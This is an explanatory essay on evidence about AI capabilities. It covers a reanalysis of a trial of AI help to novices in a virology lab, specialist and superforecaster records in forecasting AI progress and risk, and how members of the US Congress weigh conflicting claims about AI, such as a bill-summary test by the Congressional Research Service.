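The models used in the trial are now well over a year old, and developers released four new ones while it was running. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) is instead a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND.

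A reanalysis looked at one core task in which people had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer, before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that beginners lacked skill with their hands. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41%. The rate may be lower for beginners in general, since those who chose correctly were probably already more capable.

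Rodriguez and colleagues found the models had often given wrong advice, especially in reply to poorly worded questions. This complicates the contrast between written tests and practical work, because the models failed a beginner at a step that involved no practical work. It also means part of the problem could disappear as models improve. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger effect.

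Some other evidence already looks more favourable to AI. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that language models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. This is consistent with the Active Site trial, because writing a plan is closer to the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study. The institute also reported that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That result is harder to interpret without knowing how many would have succeeded without one, as five people did in the Active Site trial.

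The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. If so, a trial of beginners could understate how useful AI is to the people most able to misuse it. Developers are also writing tests that more closely resemble ordinary laboratory work, though these still measure the model and not the person using it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because tests built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss how ambiguous real results are.

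Respondents to the second survey also predicted the results of repeating the trial. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of beginners with language models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range given how badly the same people had predicted the first trial. Having a measured starting point should help them, but they again expect slow progress until 2030, as the first group did when they underestimated AI progress by more than five years.

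## Forecasting tournaments: specialists and generalists on AI progress

Before it ran the virology surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which compared specialists and superforecasters on dozens of questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Enough of the questions now have answers to show that the specialists predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated that progress, however, and it is hard to establish why the specialists came closer.

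### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's summaries reverse these numbers, but the post on AI risk that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute lists answers from 88 superforecasters, so there can't have been only 80. The experts worked on AI, climate, nuclear weapons, biological threats or dangers to human survival in general. In the results below, "domain experts" are those answering questions about their own subject.

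*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again and made new individual forecasts. In a fourth stage, participants could also read another team's arguments. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

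The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 cannot be checked in time to pay the participants, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will say. The institute hoped that people who understand everyone's reasoning also forecast well, and there is some evidence of this for short-range questions.

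### Four AI results

The tournament had 59 main questions, many of them covering several dates, which made 172 items in all. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Three concern the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth is whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students.

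| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Some of these errors are small. The specialists thought the QuALITY result almost as likely as not, so it should hardly have surprised them. But both groups underestimated AI all four times, which counts against them.

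The specialists gave each of the four outcomes between about two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but this is valid only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who expected it would have done well on every question. The evidence is therefore probably closer to what a single question would provide.

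The tournament also had few AI specialists. About thirty answered the questions on AI risk, but Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* counts only nine who gave a date for advanced AI and five who estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. With groups this small, one or two people can change the median noticeably.

### Scoring the olympiad forecast

AI did reach gold standard, so the Brier scores (lower is better) are:

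- domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835;
- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955.

Both groups scored far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question, and the specialists did only slightly better than the superforecasters.

The specialists gave the olympiad result an 8.6% chance, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. The Brier score makes this gap look small because the two forecasts are only about six percentage points apart. If we had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress, then after the olympiad we should have raised the probability that the specialists had it from 50% to 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.023), or about 79%. That leaves about a one in five chance that the superforecasters had the better picture and an unlikely event happened.

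If AI had failed to win gold, the specialists would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.001. Both scores would have looked excellent, and few people would have cared about the difference.

### Insight, or an expectation of fast progress?

The tournament also asked about climate technology, where progress was slow. Specialists again expected more progress than superforecasters did, but this time the superforecasters were more accurate.

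| Measure in 2024 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

On all six questions, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate where progress turned out to be fast and less accurate where it was slow. A general tendency to expect a lot from technologies in one's own field would explain this pattern, even if the specialists had no special insight into AI.

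The AI and climate specialists were presumably mostly different people, so the comparison cannot show that any individual was habitually optimistic, though optimists may be more likely to enter either field. "Optimism" is also slightly inaccurate, because the experts expected more disasters than the superforecasters did, as well as faster progress. Perhaps they expected bigger changes in general.

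Converted to odds, the specialists' forecasts were between 2.7 and 4.3 times the superforecasters' on all four AI questions. Both groups thought the QuALITY result the most likely and the olympiad gold the least likely. If the specialists had known which tasks AI would master first, they should have disagreed with the superforecasters much more about some tasks than others. The two groups seem to have had similar views about which tasks were hard, but the specialists expected everything to happen sooner.

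That could still be insight, since the overall speed of progress was probably the most important thing to know about AI in 2022, and a specialist could have had good reasons to expect fast progress. But none of the four questions was about an AI task where progress was disappointing. Someone who expected rapid progress in every technology would have beaten both groups on AI, so we can't judge from these results how much the specialists understood.

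### Simple rules beat individual forecasters

Across all 38 items, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This resembles Tetlock's earlier result for political experts.

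However, individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that anyone could apply, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. If a score rose from 40 to 50 last year, the first predicts 50 for next year and the second predicts 60.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. They may not have done as well on AI. A forecast of no change would have missed the rise in the benchmark scores, and a straight line would eventually predict scores above the maximum of 100%. The result is still awkward for both groups of forecasters, because their judgement was supposed to improve on the trend.

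Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend. A government that can consult ten people would probably do better to take their median forecast than to look for the best-qualified person, and it should compare that median with the extrapolated trend.

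### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The institute also hoped to learn whom to believe about much larger questions. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for 2100:

| Risk from AI by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
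| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The institute compared how accurately participants had predicted the events of 2022 to 2025 with their estimates of long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. If the people who feared AI had predicted those events unusually well, we would have some reason to take their fears more seriously.

The short-run questions may have been poor at separating the two sides. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, notes that specialists and superforecasters often answered them similarly while disagreeing strongly about the risks the questions were meant to predict. Forecasters who expect the same thing in 2024 get the same score for 2024, however much they worry about the risks. Many of the 38 items also had nothing to do with AI. The missing correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether either side is right.

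Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate barely changed either side's views, although participants could earn money by persuading others. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they no longer risk an embarrassing result. That explanation also applies to superforecasters, since they too barely changed their minds.

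Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among domain experts, the top fifth (just five people) put the risk of extinction from AI at only 0.24%. These results may be weak support for the superforecasters, who scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their high scores may show only that they knew their colleagues' opinions.

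Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. The superforecasters put humanity's chance of surviving until then at 99.6%, and the specialists put it at 97%. The ratio between these is 1.03, compared with 3.7 for the olympiad, so survival would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they could expect the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups were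 much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The worried group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics gave them 30%. Much of their disagreement was apparently about when AI would become dangerous.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT recorded what people thought at one time, before ChatGPT was released. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same pool of people repeatedly. LEAP compares the answers of AI scientists, people who work in the industry, policy researchers and economists with those of superforecasters and the public.

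In the panel's early surveys, forecasts did not differ systematically between disciplines. This suggests that a technical background alone makes little difference to what people expect from AI. If training in computer science made people much better at forecasting AI progress, we might expect computer scientists' forecasts to differ from economists'. The training could still be useful, because the economists on the panel may have learned what they know about AI from computer scientists.

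The public generally expects less progress than the experts, though not on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts from the fourth survey, in November and December 2025, of the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030. The median forecast was 92 gigawatts among experts, 86 among superforecasters and 83 among the public, up from 36 in 2024. However, the public expected tiny companies worth $10 billion slightly sooner than the experts did.

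LEAP is young, so few of its forecasts have come due, but one from the same survey has already proved too low. The median expert expected AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the survey, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast.

The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the post pointed out that the test set had only fifteen, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Several earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had. The benchmark also changes its problems regularly, and later sets may be harder. Even so, the error was in the same direction as in the XPT, and these specialists made it after three years of evidence that AI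 was advancing faster than expected.

Panelists also disagreed within each group. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, far above the experts' median forecast of 33%. Someone who chose an adviser only because she was a superforecaster or an expert could have predicted little about her forecast.

The panel has since raised its expectations. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, the share of experts who think AI will most probably be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% in the first survey to 53% in the eighth. Over the same period, the most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

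Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. Assuming that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and AI specialists expected it in 2046. The definitions differ, so the dates don't show how far either group's forecast moved, but the order has reversed. If superforecasters were too slow to take AI seriously in 2022, they seem to have partly corrected this.

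Some LEAP questions are hard to interpret. In one, forecasters read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Critics objected to treating the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. They also objected that even the slowest scenario assumed considerable progress, which left no suitable answer for anyone who expected AI to stall.

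The AGI question has a related problem, because it depends on when panelists will agree that AGI exists. A sceptical panel could take years to agree after such a system appeared. The rise in "technology of the century" is also easy to misread, because the figure counts each person's most probable answer. Someone whose confidence in that answer moves from 48% to 52% may switch category.

### How wording changes AI researchers' forecasts

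Question wording is a bigger problem in the AI Impacts surveys, which ask AI researchers when machines will match people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and responded in late 2023. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

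The answers to the two questions are 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do everything a plumber does better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the plumber's job. Slow adoption or a preference for human staff cannot reasonably explain the difference, because both questions were about what machines would be able to do. Respondents may have pictured something different in each case, perhaps writing a paragraph for "task" and a surgeon at work for "occupation".

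The form of the question also affects the answers. Researchers tend to give later dates when they are given a year and asked for the probability than when they are given a probability and asked for the year. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but the median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so its probability should have been no higher.

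Researchers' forecasts can also change quickly. In a 2016 survey, they put the date when AI could do all tasks at 2061. In 2022 they put it at 2060, and a year later at 2047. That could be a sensible reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but a minister who deferred to AI researchers in 2022 would have planned for a date that they moved 13 years earlier within about a year.

XPT participants made similar mistakes. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, but a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as growth of that size. The median AI specialist gave 5% and 15%. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, and if each person had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too. The name "transformative AI" seems to have made the same event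 sound more plausible, especially to the specialists.

Estimates of very small probabilities are even less stable. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a commenter noted that members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than in percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, since the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, but nobody tested it, and even an effect a thousand times weaker would be as large as the gap between many of the participants.

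### Whether to defer to superforecasters on AI

Those who trust specialists can argue that generalists used the wrong history. Forecasters often start from a base rate, how often similar things have happened before. For AI in 2022, the obvious base rate came from a long series of unmet promises, and XPT teams cited this record when they argued that advanced AI was far away. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, as saying that many of the others suspected recent progress was more of the same hype.

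A base rate of past AI failures is useful only if the old cases resemble the new one, and language models work very differently from the programs that disappointed people in the 1970s. By 2022 specialists knew about scaling laws, the finding that language models improve fairly regularly as developers give them more data and computing power. Someone who knew only the history of failed promises would not have had this reason to expect higher benchmark scores.

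The XPT results fit this argument, but the tournament may not have tested it properly. McCluskey noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The organisers seem to have chosen experts partly for their publications on catastrophic risks, and someone can write well about the dangers of AI without training a model. If few of the experts understood how language models work, their better forecasts must have come mainly from something else, such as following the news about AI more closely.

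On the other hand, the most important questions about AI are what Ballantyne calls hybridized. To judge whether AI could cause human extinction, it helps to know about military defence, disease, supply chains and how governments react to danger. XPT teams who doubted the risk pointed out, for example, that millions of people live in remote places and would be very hard to kill. An engineer who has built a language model knows no more about this than a well-read generalist, and probably less about how governments behave.

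Specialists in AI risk may also have entered the field because they already held strong views about it. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. They also reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Those who stayed through months of debate about human extinction may have been unusually open to the idea that it could happen. This is a good reason to doubt that the 3% estimate represents AI experts in general, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high.

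Hadshar warns that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields, distant dates or unprecedented events, and AI risk involves all three. The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% is disputed and does not provide that evidence.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above the median of either group in the tournament, and had to decide how far to defer to its participants. He thought they were able and the incentives well designed, so he had few of his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts. After some hesitation he lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25%. He did not lower it further, mainly because he had read some of the sceptics' arguments in McCluskey's account, such as the claim that AI could not understand causality, and found them weak.

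It is reasonable to give less weight to experts' authority once we can examine their reasons. But Alexander heard about the sceptics from McCluskey, an opponent of theirs who was more worried about AI than most superforecasters. The rule also suits anyone who does not want to change their mind, because people tend to find arguments against their own position weak. Alexander admits with some amusement that the superforecasters and experts had also refused to defer to each other.

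For questions about what AI will be able to do in the next two or three years, the record favours giving specialists somewhat more weight than superforecasters, and expecting more progress than either group predicts. It provides no similar reason to prefer either group's forecasts about extinction. Officials may not always need to choose between the groups, because both gave AI the largest share when Hadshar and the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent global catastrophes. In the final survey, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on prevention.

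## Members of the US Congress judging AI from briefings and personal use

Members of the US Congress have to vote on AI even when they don't know whom to believe. Few have built an AI system or kept a record of their forecasts, so they rely on others to tell them what AI can do, and many of those people want something from them. In 2026 one House panel discussed a model that, according to its developer, could break into banks. Another heard that AI almost never wrote an acceptable summary of a bill. Both claims may have been accurate, but members had no good way to reconcile them.

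### What members have to go on

Hearings are members' most visible source of information about AI. In the House, each member usually gets five minutes to question a witness. *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) describes a January 2026 hearing with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. The main exchanges concerned state laws, foreign regulation, government stakes in technology companies and federal purchases of the chatbot Grok. Congress should discuss these subjects, but the exchanges taught members little about what AI systems can do.

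Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that briefings sponsored by AI companies take the place of independent advice on the hardest questions. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together $6 million, though not all of this concerned AI. Moran (2026) says in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 lobbyists. A briefing can mislead without containing anything false if, for example, a company shows a member ten tasks that its model does well and leaves out ten that it does badly.

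Members also depend on their staff, who are often no better informed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, told Transformer that staff come to him because the boss wants to "do something on AI" but has given no other direction. His foundation trains mid-career staff, and programmes such as TechCongress place technologists in members' offices. Critics say that such fellowships too often have links to the industry. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit, also trains staff. Wilson (2026), one of its directors, stressed in testimony that it favours no vendor and relies on charitable funding.

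Members and staff also use chatbots themselves. In January 2023 Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, read an AI-generated speech on the House floor after he and his team had edited it several times. That June the House gave 200 staff licences for one AI tool and asked them to report what they did with it, according to the Committee on House Administration (2024), which oversees the House's internal operations. Three years later an amendment summary from Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, reached the Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. She said that "most staff" use AI, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Members and staff can learn something about drafting from using these tools, but they may generalise too far from the few tasks they try. The committee also found that vendors had added AI to software that House offices already had, so members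 and staff may not know how much AI they are using.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once employed its own experts to advise it on technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972, and the office began work in 1974. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced about 750 reports, according to Transformer, on subjects including acid rain and the accuracy of lie detectors. They ranged from quick answers to analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The office usually described several policy options and their likely effects, and left the choice to members.

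The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, could contradict powerful people. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and in 1995 the new Congress stopped funding the office, which then cost $22 million a year. Critics said its full studies often took more than a year and that other agencies could do the work. Some Republicans also thought it leaned towards the Democrats, and the missile paper had reinforced that impression. But the party was divided, and Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led the attempt to save the office. Moran, writing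 in a left-wing magazine, says the closure promoted ignorance and deference to industry. Moran's account omits the complaint about slowness, which matters even more for AI because it changes every few months.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since taken up part of the work. Its science and technology team, set up in 2019, has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

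Moran wants Congress to rebuild the old office. Transformer also discusses expanding the auditor's team, hiring more committee staff and creating a congressional office for regulation. Rebuilding the old office has supporters on both left and right, and would be legally simple because Congress never repealed the 1972 law. Zach Graves, who argued alongside Kosar for a revival in 2018, thinks an equivalent office would now cost nearly $100 million a year. The old budget was equal to $45 million in today's money.

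The usual argument against rebuilding the office is that voters already think Congress has too many staff. Opponents can also argue that it would duplicate some of the work of the auditor's team and the Congressional Research Service. The old design may no longer suit Congress, because the office answered to committees, which Graves says matter less than they did in the 1990s. Whether a rebuilt office would be too slow is harder to assess. Germany kept its own parliamentary office, which published a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT. That is quick for a parliament, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then.

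A new office would probably predict AI progress no better than the specialists in the forecasting tournaments, who underestimated it. It could do more good by helping members interpret evidence about existing systems, help that they badly needed in June 2026.

### The bill summary test

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, provides members with nonpartisan research. Twelve of its analysts write the bill summaries on the public website Congress.gov, but they can't keep up, so thousands of bills have no summary or get one late, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*. In March 2024 the interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House panel that CRS was developing five AI models to help, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported. He was already cautious because the news company Politico had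 begun selling AI-written bill summaries, and those that CRS checked "did not pass the test", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

The Committee on House Administration held a hearing on 25 June about how the Congressional Research Service (CRS) should use AI, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026). Karen Donfried, by then the director of CRS, reported the results of the service's own test. CRS had used six AI products to summarize about 1,000 bills. Its staff reviewed 3,000 of the summaries, and fewer than 3% met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

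Members of both parties took the test result as evidence about AI in general. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said policymakers "can't have a false sense of security of the accuracy of AI". Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, said he loved AI but "We should be skeptical", and he worried about partisan answers from chatbots. First Branch Forecast reported that some members nodded along, as if the figure confirmed what they already thought. Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican, asked a chatbot during the hearing whether AI should replace CRS and told the committee it had answered "probably not", though that answer was worth very little if the chatbot was as unreliable as the test suggested.

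Donfried also generalised beyond the test, which had covered summaries of bills. When Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked how AI might help members' offices to answer constituents, Donfried replied that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis" and that offices should come to CRS first, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. AI might do better or worse at a different task, such as writing a letter that explains how to claim a veteran's benefit.

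### What the test could support

With so many summaries, chance should not have moved the figure by more than about one percentage point. The doubts are about which models CRS tested, what it asked them to do and what the figure leaves out.

The models CRS tested were probably old. Donfried said at the hearing that developers had released the products over the last two years, but she wrote in her testimony that the testing took place in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. If the written date is right, the results were at least 21 months old when members heard them. First Branch Forecast reports that CRS used the free versions. Until May 2024, free users got GPT-3.5, essentially the model OpenAI launched ChatGPT with in 2022. Newer models would very likely do better, but nobody can say how much without a new test.

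Summarising a bill is also difficult because CRS has to explain how it would change existing law. A bill may say only that "2026" is replaced with "2029" in a certain section of a law. To explain the effect, the writer has to know whether that section pays for school meals or bans a pesticide. A chatbot given only the bill would have to rely on its training for the text of the law, or guess. Donfried gave few details of the method, so members could not tell whether the testers had also supplied the law.

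A summary can also fail when most of its statements are correct. If a summary makes twenty statements and each has an 84% chance of being right, all twenty will be right only about 3% of the time (0.84²⁰). The rejected summaries could have been this accurate, though there is no evidence that they were. The average may also hide differences between products. If all six wrote the same number of summaries, one could have passed 18% of the time and the other five never, which would still average 3%.

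Members also didn't hear how often an analyst's first draft would pass the same review, or whether correcting an AI draft takes less time than writing one from scratch. The service needed to know whether correcting was faster in order to clear its backlog. The answer isn't obvious, since the programmers in METR's study spent much of their time checking and repairing what AI had written.

Another part of the Library of Congress had already found that AI's results can vary widely between similar tasks. Conklin (2024) told Congress about tests in which AI produced catalogue records for books. Some results were over 99% accurate for titles and other standardised fields, but in the early experiments AI agreed with a human cataloguer on subject headings only about 25% of the time. A committee that heard only about titles would have thought AI could do nearly all the cataloguing.

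The test does support the narrow conclusion that CRS was right not to publish what these products wrote. CRS acted on roughly that conclusion. It now wants to use AI for separate steps of the work, such as spotting which bills are about to reach a vote, and has identified seven such uses. In fiscal 2027 it plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, also focused on a particular task. She asked whether CRS could build its own model for bill summaries, and learned that this would depend on money to train one on legislative data.

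The committee had heard contrary evidence at the start of the same hearing. In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, praised an AI tool built by the staff of Keith Self, a Texas Republican. The tool summarises bills and suggests tactics for the House floor, and each analysis costs less than a dollar. Steil called this "early proof" that AI can help members with such work, but he gave no figure for its accuracy, so members could not compare it with the failure rate they heard for the tools in the CRS test. Running the tool on 100 of the bills from that test and giving the results to the same reviewers would have allowed a comparison.

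### The April roundtable

Earlier in the year, members had reacted to much more alarming claims. In April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model it said was so good at getting past computer security that only selected customers could use it. AP reported that many members were openly worried. Government testers also examined the model, but members were reacting to the company's own account.

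Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who served as a Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, liked the prospect of AI curing diseases but had no faith that Congress would pass sensible safeguards. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was more cheerful. He compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked what districts could do to attract AI firms.

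Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don’t think it’s going to kill us", though he also wanted the government to fund research on AI safety. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group, warned that the United States could lose its lead if Congress neglected national security. Members could not learn from either answer whether Anthropic's claims were true.

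The two sessions took place within three months of each other, and the evidence differed in almost every respect:

| | CRS test | Anthropic's claims about Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Model | free versions of six products, probably from 2024 or earlier | a restricted model announced in 2026 |
| Task | explaining how bills would change the law | getting past computer security |
| Who judged the results | CRS staff | the developer |
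| What the organisation might gain | funding, and a reason to keep its analysts | customers, and influence over regulation |

A model could be excellent at finding weaknesses in software and still misstate what a bill does to the tax code. The two sessions covered different models and different tasks, so the CRS result gives almost no reason to doubt Anthropic, and Anthropic's announcement gives little reason to think that Mythos could clear the backlog of summaries. But a member who attended only the June hearing could reasonably have concluded that AI was overrated, while one who attended only the roundtable might have wanted emergency legislation. A member who followed both could easily have decided that the experts contradict one another and that the safest course was to follow the party leadership.

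### A novice facing two experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't check much of what they say because it is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that people outside the field can't tell whether it is true. He considered five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the agreement of other experts.

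Suppose one witness tells a committee that within two years AI will let amateurs shut down hospital computers, and another says it will not. A member who cannot follow the technical **arguments** may still notice that one witness answers every objection and the other avoids them. Goldman thinks this can be indirect evidence of expertise, but a witness may also be quick and fluent because he debates for a living. When each member has five minutes, the witnesses rarely get to answer each other. Members therefore mostly cannot judge expertise by listening to arguments. They do better when they ask for facts that anyone can understand, such as which model the witness tested, when, on what task, and who marked the results. Those questions would have exposed most of the weaknesses in the CRS evidence.

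The member could instead count how many other experts agree with each witness. This helps only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose the member thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each expert would call it dangerous 70% of the time if it is and 40% of the time if it is not. One warning raises the probability of danger to 64%. Five independent warnings raise it to 94%, but if four of the experts would repeat whatever the first one said, it stays at 64%. A member usually can't tell whether the opinions are independent. Five company briefings may draw on the same talking points, and researchers who worry about AI often know one another, as do the superforecasters who doubt the danger. Agreement is therefore not a reliable guide unless somebody traces where each opinion came from.

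Credentials would help a member of Congress dismiss an impostor, but not choose between two qualified people. They also certify only particular skills. The roundtable speakers quoted by AP included a law professor, a former Pentagon official and the founder of a think tank. Their experience was relevant, but their qualifications don't show that they can judge whether a model could break into a bank. Donfried's background is in foreign policy, and her evidence carried weight because her analysts know what a correct summary looks like. That is a good reason to trust them about summaries, but it doesn't extend to AI as a whole.

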